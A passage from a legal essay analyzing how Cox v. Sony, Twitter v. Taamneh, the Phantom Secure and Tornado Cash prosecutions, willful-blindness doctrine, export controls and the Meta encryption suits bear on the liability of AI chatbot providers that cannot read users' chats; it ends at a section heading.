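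Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice. If more notices came, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber telephoned. After 13 notices it could close the account. It closed 32 accounts for infringement during the period, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The music companies presented messages in which employees complained about the notices and preferred to keep the subscribers' money. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it.

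A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, rejected vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept supplying a service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

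On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and six of them joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. The Court held that only inducement or a service tailored to infringement can prove the intent that contributory liability requires. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and its warnings and suspensions discouraged it. Its service was not tailored to infringement, since internet access has substantial lawful uses. Thomas wrote that a provider is not contributorily liable merely because it knows about infringement and does too little to stop it.

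The music companies objected that this would make the safe harbor pointless, because Congress would have no reason to protect providers that expel repeat infringers if nobody could sue the providers that kept them. Thomas answered that the safe harbor only creates defenses. Under the statute's express terms, failing to qualify for it does not count against a provider's other defenses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. In her view, *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other forms of liability, including aiding and abetting, and Thomas had ruled them out without explaining why. She described a customer who tells a store he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the store can sell him one without fear of liability. She also thought Cox was now free to drop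 its warning system.

She would still have ruled for Cox, because it did not know who was infringing. A notice identified only a connection, and Cox could not tell whether the infringer was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. "That informational gap is fatal here," she wrote. Her approach therefore leaves more room than Thomas's for arguments about ignorance. An AI account usually belongs to one person, so a well-documented complaint might give the provider the knowledge that Cox lacked. A provider that had deliberately created an informational gap would then face the argument that it was willfully blind. Sotomayor did not discuss that argument because Cox had not created its gap deliberately.

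The majority opinion has attracted heavy criticism. Ochoa points out that the word "only" is new. The Court had previously recognized inducement and the lack of substantial lawful uses as two ways to prove contributory liability, and Thomas made them the only two. Thomas took his definition of a tailored service from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*. That opinion, written for three justices, never used the word "tailored" and did not describe the two ways as exclusive. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, agree that the majority opinion misdescribes earlier cases and "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", though they warn critics against focusing on details and missing the larger point.

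These are good criticisms of the reasoning, but lower courts must follow the rule. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a decision against another internet provider, Grande, and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Cox*.

### What remains of *Aimster*

The music industry would probably still win against Aimster today, because Aimster's tutorial and Club Aimster were specific acts that encouraged infringement, much like those in *Grokster*.

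It is less clear that Aimster was a tailored service. Posner asked how people actually used it and ruled against the company because it produced no evidence of lawful use. Thomas's definition instead depends on whether a service is *capable* of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Posner thought of several for Aimster, such as new bands giving away their songs. A court might still find these uses too trivial to be substantial, but the industry would take a risk by relying on Aimster's failure to produce evidence. It would do better to rely on the tutorial and the club.

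Posner's statement that willful blindness is knowledge now adds little to a claim for contributory copyright infringement. Suppose a court finds that a chatbot provider strongly believed a particular account was copying novels and encrypted the account's chats to avoid confirming it. The court can then treat the provider as if it knew. But Cox actually knew about particular accounts and still won, and willful blindness cannot leave a provider worse off than actual knowledge would. The cost test doesn't help such a claim either, because it made a provider liable for doing too little to stop infringement, and Thomas rejected that basis for liability.

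Encrypting chats so that it cannot read them also gives the provider no extra protection against contributory copyright claims. Under *Cox*, a provider that could read every chat would be equally protected, as long as it did nothing to encourage infringement.

Willful blindness can still matter in an inducement claim. In *Grokster*, Souter borrowed copyright's inducement rule from patent law. The Supreme Court later held in *Global-Tech* that willful blindness can supply the knowledge that patent inducement requires. A company might advertise a chatbot as a way to get the full text of any bestseller without paying, encrypt the chats, and then claim not to know that the books are under copyright. A court could use willful blindness to reject that excuse, but the company would be liable because of its advertising.

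Trademark law has not changed in the same way. Ochoa notes that under the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Inwood v. Ives*, a company is liable if it keeps supplying someone who it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. The Second Circuit has applied this rule to online services, and Cabranes quotes the court's warning that a provider with reason to suspect its users of infringement cannot protect itself "by looking the other way". If people used an image generator to make counterfeit labels, the provider's ignorance could therefore matter more than in a copyright suit. Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* should change the trademark rule too.

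### Ignoring complaints

Six days after *Cox*, a federal trial court in California declined to dismiss any of the three copyright theories in a suit against Twitter, now X. The photographer Michael Grecco's company had sued over images that users posted there, alleging that it had sent more than 100 takedown notices and that Twitter did nothing about them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

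The firm provisionally concludes that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. On this reading, Thomas's opinion covers a company with a working, if halfhearted, system for handling complaints, but not one that throws complaints away. The opinion offers some support for this, because Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings and suspensions when he found that it had not induced anyone to infringe.

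But the reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of *Cox*. Thomas used the warnings as additional evidence that Cox had not encouraged infringement, but he did not make them a condition of his rule. A company that ignores 100 notices knows about infringement and does too little about it, and he said that combination was not enough. Sotomayor, who disliked the rule, also read it as leaving Cox free to stop responding. Ochoa thinks that, under a literal reading of *Cox*, even a provider that knows of specific infringing files does not induce infringement unless it takes some affirmative step to promote it. One court had already distinguished the decision, on grounds he calls "tenuous".

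The *Grecco* ruling also came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the photographer's allegations were true. The company had allegedly received clear notices and ignored them, which is different from building a service whose conversations nobody at the company can read. The ruling is therefore stronger evidence that ignoring complaints is legally risky than that encrypting conversations is. A provider can easily avoid the first risk, since it can read a complaint and close an account without decrypting anything.

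### Suits against AI companies

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicted in April that *Cox* would make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users generate. Copyright owners soon began to drop such claims. The New York Times and the Daily News had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of materially contributing to infringement by users of their AI products. After *Cox*, the newspapers agreed to drop this claim against OpenAI.

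The court orders quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* show that little remained of the contributory claims. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the newspapers' claims against both companies with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. He also refused to let them add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late. The publisher Ziff Davis abandoned its contributory claim too. Stein dismissed the part about OpenAI's newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis can bring that part again.

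Advance Local Media and its co-plaintiffs, another group of news publishers, dropped their contributory infringement claim against an AI company. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most of the remaining claims will be dropped too. Copyright owners would need evidence of inducement, because a general-purpose model can produce non-infringing work and so is hard to call a service tailored to infringement.

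Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is relying on the same point against the film and television companies suing it. In July 2026 it asked for judgment on their contributory infringement claim without a trial. *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Midjourney argues there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce any. If the studios could show that Midjourney had advertised pictures of their characters, the claim would look more like *Grokster*.

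The exception so far is *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. A group of authors alleged that NVIDIA's software toolkit for building language models included scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a collection of training data that contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit, like Cox's internet service, had many lawful uses. In May 2026 a federal court in California let the contributory claim go ahead because it targeted the scripts rather than the whole toolkit, and the scripts plausibly had no lawful use if the allegations were true.

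So a copyright owner may be able to satisfy the tailored-service test by picking out one part of a larger product, which could become important if courts widely accept this approach. An attempt to treat encryption as a separate tool for hiding infringement should fail, because encryption protects medical questions and business plans as well as piracy. The authors' case against NVIDIA also depends on what the company put into its own scripts, which it could read, and not on whether it could see its customers.

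None of this affects claims that an AI company itself infringed by copying books to train a model or by producing copies in its answers. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so neither *Cox* nor encryption helps a company against those claims.

### When the provider gives up its power to supervise

Vicarious liability also survives *Cox*. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to turn to vicarious claims. These claims require the power to supervise and a direct financial interest, but not knowledge, so a provider may ask whether it can avoid liability by making supervision impossible.

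*Luvdarts* is the best authority for saying that it can. Luvdarts conceded that the phone companies had no way of supervising how people used picture messages for copyright infringement. It argued that they could have set up a system for doing so. O'Scannlain held that this was not enough, because the Ninth Circuit judges a provider's ability to supervise by the system's "current architecture", a phrase from its *Napster* decision. The court had reasoned similarly in *Grokster*, where it found that the companies had no current ability to supervise their users and no independent duty to police them. (The Supreme Court's reversal rested on inducement.)

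O'Scannlain noted, however, that a provider's failure to build controls might be circumstantial evidence that it wanted to promote infringement, which would support a contributory claim. He added that Luvdarts would have lost even if the carriers had some duty to acquire the power to supervise, because the company had not explained how its proposed system would work, what it would cost or whether it was cheap enough to justify liability. This puts the burden on the copyright owner to identify a workable precaution, whereas Posner had required Aimster to show that precautions were too expensive.

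The phone companies never had that power, though, so a chatbot provider that could read conversations last year and has since encrypted them is in a slightly different position. If a court looks only at the current architecture, the change should still protect the provider from vicarious claims about what users do afterward. It would not erase liability for earlier infringement, and internal emails saying that the purpose of the encryption was to keep pirates as customers could be used as evidence in an inducement claim.

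Aspen's view in *Aimster*, which most courts share, was less favorable to providers. He found that the right to expel users gave a provider enough control, and an AI provider that cannot read its users' chats can still close their accounts. *Luvdarts* does not fully resolve this problem, because the plaintiffs there conceded the whole issue of supervision.

The better test would be whether the provider can use its power against the infringement at issue. If a record company shows that a named account is publishing copied lyrics from a chatbot, the provider can stop it by closing the account, so encryption does not excuse a failure to act. If nobody outside has seen the copying and the provider cannot see it either, a general power to close accounts gives the provider little ability to supervise that copying. A provider could also give up its power to close accounts, but then it could not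 carry out the policy of terminating repeat infringers that the copyright safe harbor requires.

A provider may also win on the second requirement, a direct financial interest. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability in *Cox* because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The music companies showed that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid higher fees for using more data, but the court reasoned that heavy users might have been streaming films lawfully or playing video games. It also found no evidence that people chose Cox or paid it more for the chance to infringe.

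The same reasoning would help a chatbot provider that charges a flat subscription, and probably one that charges by the amount of text it processes. Ochoa thinks some courts may find a direct benefit where a service makes its money from advertising, as Grokster and StreamCast did. He also thinks an honest reading of *Cox* should make vicarious liability equally problematic for internet access companies, though the Supreme Court did not decide the point.

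## Helping crime: Twitter v. Taamneh, Phantom Secure and Tornado Cash

Victims of the AI misuse that people fear most, such as fraud, hacking and violence, would probably sue the provider for aiding and abetting. Prosecutors might also charge the provider with conspiracy, which means agreeing with others to commit a crime. Liability for either depends partly on what the provider knew, so being unable to read users' content could matter more here than in contributory copyright claims after *Cox*.

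### What the platforms knew in *Taamneh*

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal statute that lets US nationals recover damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

The family alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit members and raise money, and that the companies knew but failed to remove the accounts. The platforms' software recommended ISIS videos to people likely to watch them. Google had allegedly approved some of the videos for advertising and shared the revenue with ISIS. But the family did not allege that the gunman had used any of the platforms to plan the attack.

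In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The companies knew that ISIS was somewhere among their billion-plus users, but they had not given it special treatment, and their software recommended its videos the same way it recommended everyone else's. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the family had to show that the companies helped someone commit the Istanbul attack, not just that they helped ISIS in general.

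How much a defendant must know depends on how much it helped. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts consider the two "in tandem", so a weak showing of one requires a stronger showing of the other. Thomas drew on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a homeowner. The court held the burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, liable for the killing, although she took no part in the burglary and did not know he was planning it. Because she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods for years, she needed only a general awareness of his crimes to be liable.

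A chatbot provider falls between Hamilton and the platforms. If its model writes a fraud ring's letter and translates it into four languages, the provider has helped more than a platform does by hosting a video. The victims would argue that they therefore need less proof of knowledge. The provider would answer that its model writes letters for anybody who asks and that no employee chose to help this customer. The provider probably has the better argument, because Thomas relied heavily on the fact that the platforms treated all their users alike.

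He left open the possibility that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon might fit the second description. The law firm Akerman points out that Justice Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was narrow.

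Under *Taamneh*, being unable to read chats helps the provider somewhat, because it usually has only the general knowledge that the Court found insufficient. If its staff read the ring's conversations, it would know about a specific fraud, and continuing to serve the ring could bring it closer to liability. The provider loses this advantage when a bank sends it good evidence about a particular account.

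### What *Smith & Wesson* added

Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers raised the closely related question of whether a company must find out which of its customers are breaking the law. Mexico alleged that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew this. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Kagan accepted that the manufacturers could do more to identify those dealers and cut off their supply. But that was little more than the family had alleged in *Taamneh*. She concluded, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that aiding and abetting requires a company to participate in a crime as something it wishes to bring about.

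Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not tried to make serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Kagan answered that federal law did not require this and that the omission did not show that the manufacturers had joined in the crimes. An AI provider could make a similar argument about encryption. The comparison is imperfect, because the provider has added a feature that may hinder the police, while the gun makers only left out one that would have helped them. But it helps the provider that the Court did not infer a wish to assist criminals from a design that made crimes harder to trace.

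Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine a year. It also gave him special discounts for his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and kept selling after the Bureau of Narcotics warned that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

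The pharmacy could tell from the size of Tate's orders that something was wrong, without watching him treat patients. An AI provider that cannot read prompts can often still see how many an account sends. High volume alone would prove little, since a lawful business may send millions. But if the police warned the provider about an account and the provider's sales staff responded by offering the customer a bulk discount, the case would start to look like *Direct Sales*.

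*Smith & Wesson* does not protect AI companies against every kind of claim. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a federal statute bars most other suits, including ordinary negligence suits, against gun makers over criminal misuse of their products. No comparable statute protects AI companies.

### Phantom Secure: phones that the company could wipe

Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold phones for sending encrypted messages. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, pleaded guilty in October 2018 to a racketeering conspiracy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Encrypted Communications Company Pleads Guilty to Operating a Criminal Enterprise* (2018), he admitted in his plea agreement that the company supplied phones to drug traffickers and that they used them to distribute at least 450 kilograms of cocaine. He agreed to an $80 million forfeiture judgment. A judge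 later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

Ramos was the first executive whom the United States convicted for knowingly providing traffickers with encrypted infrastructure, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in UNODC's *Phantom Secure*. The case could therefore look like a warning to anyone who sells encryption. But the record contained much more than encryption:

- **Customers.** A new customer needed a personal reference from an existing one.
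- **Servers.** The company kept its servers in Panama and Hong Kong to put messages beyond the reach of the police.
- **Wiping.** Ramos and his associates remotely erased phones that the police had seized. The U.S. Department of Justice says the company guaranteed to destroy the evidence on a phone if it fell into the hands of the police or an informant had compromised it.
- **Ramos's own statements.** According to the criminal complaint, he told undercover agents posing as traffickers that the company had made the phones for drug trafficking too.

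Phantom Secure's wiping of phones is especially damaging because the company did it in response to particular investigations. Many lawful services let people erase a lost phone, and an AI provider may delete every user's chats after each request, but neither practice singles out evidence of a crime. If a provider learned that the police were investigating a customer and then erased that customer's chats, it would be doing much the same as Phantom Secure.

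Ramos could not defend himself by saying he had never read the messages, because other evidence showed what he knew. But he pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether selling the encrypted phones would have been a crime without that evidence. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge of conspiring to distribute drugs.

### Tornado Cash: code that its makers said they could not control

The founders of Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that made payments on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum difficult to trace, argued in their defense that they lacked control. They could see much of what was happening, because Ethereum publishes every payment on a shared record called a blockchain. A user paid a fixed sum into a shared pool and received a secret code, then used it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. Anyone could see the deposits and withdrawals but could not easily match them.

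The pools ran on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. From 2020 the founders could no longer change the contracts that held the money, though they still ran a website that made the pools easier to use.

In August 2023 prosecutors charged two of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiracies to launder money, to violate US sanctions, and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The charges included laundering hundreds of millions of dollars for the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, according to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023). Semenov remained at large. A Dutch court convicted the third founder, Alexey Pertsev, who has appealed.

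At Storm's trial in July 2025, both sides agreed that he had never communicated with the people laundering the money. The prosecution relied heavily on what the founders said to one another. In *The Storm Jury's Dilemma*, Morris describes a message in which Storm suggested that their marketing should show that Tornado Cash was "not entirely about helping bad guys". Storm also used another person's account to sell about $8 million worth of the project's digital tokens in August 2022.

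Hacking victims had written to the founders for help, according to the indictment. The founders added a screen intended to block wallets under US sanctions and announced that they were complying with the law. Prosecutors alleged that the founders privately agreed the screen would not work. A criminal could avoid it just by moving the money to another wallet first, as the law firm Venable (2025) explains. Prosecutors also showed the jury promotional T-shirts with a picture of a washing machine.

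Storm's lawyer, David Patton, explained much of this evidence differently. DL News' *Roman Storm prosecutors attack privacy 'distraction' in closing arguments* reports his argument that public payment records expose wealthy people to scams and hacks, and that Storm built Tornado Cash to protect them. Patton said the founders panicked when they learned that hackers were using it to launder a huge theft, whereas people who wanted criminal customers would have celebrated. He told the jury that Storm was guilty only if he had the goal of furthering crime, and that knowing about criminal use was not enough.

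The prosecutor, Benjamin Gianforti, called privacy a "cover story". He compared Tornado Cash to a restaurant that serves real meals but exists mainly to launder money, and said that for brief periods more than half of the deposits came from hacks or scams. His comparison resembles Posner's massage parlor in *Aimster*, except that Gianforti conceded that some people used Tornado Cash for legitimate purposes.

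On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, under a provision that covers moving money the defendant knows comes from a crime. Jurors could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. They may all have thought Storm knew about the criminal money but disagreed about whether he wanted to help the criminals. This is only a guess, because juries do not give reasons.

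Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) concludes that Storm failed to persuade the jury that he lacked control over who used the service. That may be right, but the verdict is weak evidence that giving up control never helps. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had ruled before the trial that a money-transmitting business need not control its customers' funds. The jury could therefore convict Storm on the money-transmitting charge even if it believed much of what he said about the smart contracts.

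Storm asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. In March 2026 prosecutors told her they wanted to retry him on the two undecided charges, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group whose director supports Storm. His lawyers then cited *Cox*, which the Supreme Court had just decided. Prosecutors replied that the ruling did not apply and that Storm had taken no meaningful steps to curb illegal use, The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) reports. The judge in the photographer's suit against Twitter distinguished *Cox* in a similar way.

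On April 9, 2026, Failla heard arguments on whether to acquit Roman Storm. She asked whether creating Tornado Cash was in itself a crime, and a prosecutor said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he appeared to say that this was a crime, because lawful users' money makes criminals' money harder to trace. Failla replied, "You were doing better before you started talking," according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*.

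Failla was right to be skeptical. If serving lawful customers counted as helping criminals hide among them, almost any privacy service would become more criminal as more honest people used it. She did not rule at the hearing and warned those present not to read too much into her questions. She proposed dates for a retrial at the end of the year. Storm faces up to five years in prison on the existing conviction.

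The Justice Department has also said it does not want to prosecute people merely for writing software that others misuse. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* quotes a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, as saying that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should not be responsible for other people's misuse. This is a policy about which cases to bring, so a later administration could change it, and it would not help a provider whose employees wrote messages like those in Storm's case.

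### Does the reason for not looking matter?

Prosecutors accused Storm of actual knowledge, and Ramos admitted his own. Against an AI company that cannot read its users' chats, prosecutors might have to prove willful blindness instead, and the company would say that it encrypted the chats for privacy. Courts disagree about how much such a reason should count.

The leading case against considering motive is *United States v. Heredia* (2007), which the Ninth Circuit decided en banc (with a larger panel than usual). Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car through Arizona when Border Patrol agents stopped it and found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She had noticed a strong smell of detergent in the car and did not believe her aunt's claim that fabric softener had spilled. Her mother, who was with her, seemed nervous and was carrying a lot of cash although she had no job. Heredia testified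 that she began to suspect drugs only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too late to pull over safely.

The trial judge told the jury that willful blindness could count as knowledge. Heredia argued that prosecutors should also have to prove that she avoided learning the truth in order to have a defense if she was caught. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, rejected this requirement, and the court upheld her conviction. He thought that requiring proof of deliberate avoidance already protected people who had no real choice, such as someone acting under threat.

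Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but thought motive should matter. He wrote that FedEx knows some of the many packages it carries probably contain drugs, and that nothing forces it to accept packages unopened. It leaves them closed to save time and money and to avoid offending customers. Kleinfeld feared that the majority's rule could make such a company a criminal even though it was not trying to escape criminal responsibility.

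Kozinski's rule is less threatening to FedEx than Kleinfeld suggests, because the company rarely believes it highly probable that any *particular* package contains drugs. But Kleinfeld's objection is a good one when a courier strongly suspects a single package. If he leaves it closed because the law forbids opening the mail, it seems wrong to treat him like a courier who does so because a dealer is paying him well.

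In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the philosopher and law professor Alexander Sarch offers a way to distinguish between the two couriers. He argues that people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for the interests of others. Someone who acts despite a strong suspicion takes a serious risk, but that alone may only be recklessness. People also have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before they do something that may harm others. Violating that duty badly enough, while also taking the risk, can be as culpable as knowingly doing the harm.

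Sarch therefore defends treating willful ignorance as knowledge in some cases but not all. The courier who obeys the mail law has not violated a duty to open the package, though he might still have a duty to tell a supervisor. The dealer's courier could easily check but refuses because he wants the money. Sarch's account fits our moral judgments better than Kozinski's rule does, but it is harder for a jury to apply, since jurors must decide what a reasonable person would have tried to find out.

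### A provider whose reason is privacy

If a chatbot provider encrypts all conversations from launch to protect its customers' privacy, that motive would not by itself be a defense under *Heredia*, which binds federal trial courts in California. The provider should still win on willful blindness, because it suspected nobody in particular when it launched.

Prosecutors might reply that the provider chose not to know, since it sells privacy from its own staff. It did choose not to see its users' chats, but most of what users do is innocent, and the provider did not set out to avoid learning about a crime. This answer becomes weaker as the share of unlawful use rises. If nearly all users were criminals, as Posner thought might be true of Aimster, avoiding learning what users do would be almost the same as avoiding learning about their crimes.

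The situation changes once suspicion focuses on one account, as in the earlier example of a manager who orders the staff not to open a bank's report. Privacy is a poor explanation for that order, because the report came from outside. Kozinski would not consider the manager's motive, while Kleinfeld would probably find that he gave the order to avoid responsibility. In Sarch's view, the manager has violated a duty he could easily have fulfilled. All three would treat him much as if he had read the report.

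A provider that reads the report but cannot read the chats is in a better position. It can ask the bank for more evidence, question the customer or close the account. If the evidence remains weak and the provider leaves the account open, it may have judged wrongly, but it has not avoided the facts.

A finding of willful blindness would establish only the provider's knowledge. In an aiding-and-abetting case, the victims would still have to prove the culpable participation that *Taamneh* requires. Willful blindness is a greater legal risk to a provider under statutes that make knowledge the main mental element, such as the one Storm's jury applied.

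### Export controls and "self-blinding"

US export controls deal with deliberate ignorance more directly. They require companies to get a license before sending certain goods, software and technology abroad, or before supplying certain users. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Some license requirements apply only if the exporter knows who will use the product or what they will use it for.

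The export regulations define knowledge to include positive knowledge and "awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The same definition applies to terms such as "reason to know". This standard is easier to satisfy than the test in *Global-Tech* because the government does not have to prove that the exporter took a deliberate step to avoid the truth. Such a step is just one kind of evidence of awareness.

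BIS warns companies, "Do not self-blind." In its example, a company tells its sales force to stop customers from discussing how they will use a product or where it is going. BIS says that a policy of avoiding bad information will not protect a company and will usually count against it when the agency decides on a penalty. But exporters may generally rely on what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs or a rule specifically requires an inquiry. One of the agency's examples of a warning sign is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.

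The warning focuses on information that reaches a company in the normal course of business. An AI company that never had access to users' chats has not cut off that information, but one that used to review chats and then encrypted them might have. The second company would be in a better position if it kept collecting the information that matters most for export controls, such as who its business customers are and what they plan to do.

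This definition of knowledge applies to remote computing only where an export rule does. Since 2009, BIS has generally treated letting a customer run calculations on a provider's servers as a service, not an export of the servers. So a person abroad who asks an American chatbot for help with an essay does not normally receive an export that needs a license. In those cases, whether the provider could read the request makes no difference under the export rules.

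Some export rules cover remote use. BIS announced in May 2025 that an American company may need a license to support the training of an AI model for a business headquartered in China, if the company knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The license requirement for exporting advanced chips can also depend on who will use them remotely. A cloud provider that strongly suspects such a use and avoids asking about it could count as knowing about it. Encryption would be a weak excuse, because a provider doesn't need to read a customer's data to ask who the customer is and why it wants to rent thousands of chips.

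## Encryption as a harmful design: the suits against Meta and Apple

The platforms in *Taamneh* won partly because they knew only in general terms that terrorists were using their services. Since 2023, plaintiffs in a group of child-safety suits have tried to make that kind of ignorance irrelevant. They challenge decisions that a company made for all its users, such as encrypting their messages or not scanning their photos, and what the company told the public about those decisions. A company knows about its own decisions, and its safety staff may have written down the harm they expected.

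The main defendant is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Victims of child abuse and the state of West Virginia have also sued Apple over photos in its iCloud storage service.

### A duty to report but no duty to search

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they have actual knowledge of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it is smaller. But the statute expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for CSAM.

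A service that cannot read its users' content therefore complies with the statute even if it never finds anything. It could still face liability for refusing to open a user's complaint if courts treat willful blindness as actual knowledge under the statute, as *Global-Tech* suggests they might.

The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government, is a reason to leave companies' searches voluntary. If the law forced companies to search, courts might treat them as the government's agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant.

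### What Meta expected to lose

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state alleged that Meta called its platforms safe despite internal warnings, steered children toward predatory adults, had no effective age checks and designed its products to be addictive.

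That same month, Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices could read a message. Until then, Meta had scanned Messenger for abuse material. In 2022 it made more than 27 million reports to NCMEC, or 85% of the total, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026) of Nevada's Eighth Judicial District Court.

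Meta's staff had predicted that encryption would end many of these reports, according to internal documents that New Mexico obtained and Reuters described in a story carried by BusinessWorld. In a 2019 briefing, they estimated that Meta's reports for the previous year would have fallen from 18.4 million to 6.4 million if Messenger had been encrypted. In a later version, they added that Meta would have been unable to volunteer information to the police in 600 child exploitation cases, 1,454 sextortion cases (blackmail over sexual images), 152 terrorism cases and nine threatened school shootings.

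Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, wrote in March 2019 that the company was "about to do a bad thing" (Reuters, *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*, 2026). In 2023, employees warned that 7.5 million child abuse reports a year could disappear (IBTimes UK, *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse*). An NCMEC executive told the jury that Meta had gone ahead with encryption over the organization's objections (Salvatore, *Meta Encrypted Messages At Expense Of Safety, Jury Hears*, 2026).

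The predictions were roughly right. Platforms reported seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, and NCMEC's chief legal officer told Congress that encryption on Messenger was the main cause, according to *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate* (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026).

This is good evidence that Meta lost reports, but it does not show how many more children came to harm. Many reports concern copies of the same widely shared image, sometimes sent by people who show no sign of sexual interest in children. A New Mexico police commander testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law for the volume. The estimates of lost criminal cases are more informative than the millions of lost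 reports, because each case at least involved something the police might have acted on.

Meta answered that the 2019 warnings had led it to build protections that work without reading messages. For example, it stopped adults from starting conversations with minors they did not know. Users could still report a message, which sends its contents to Meta.

### What the jury decided

*New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the jury took less than a day to find Meta liable after a trial of nearly seven weeks. It found 75,000 violations of the Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

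The violations the jury found concerned what Meta said and left out, since the judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jury did not decide that encrypting Messenger was illegal. Meta's lawyer had argued that the company repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards and "did not deceive anyone", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

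Encryption still helped the state prove its case, because the internal warnings contrasted with Meta's public assurances. A jury would have less evidence against a company that encrypts its service but makes no assurances about safety.

### What the judge ordered

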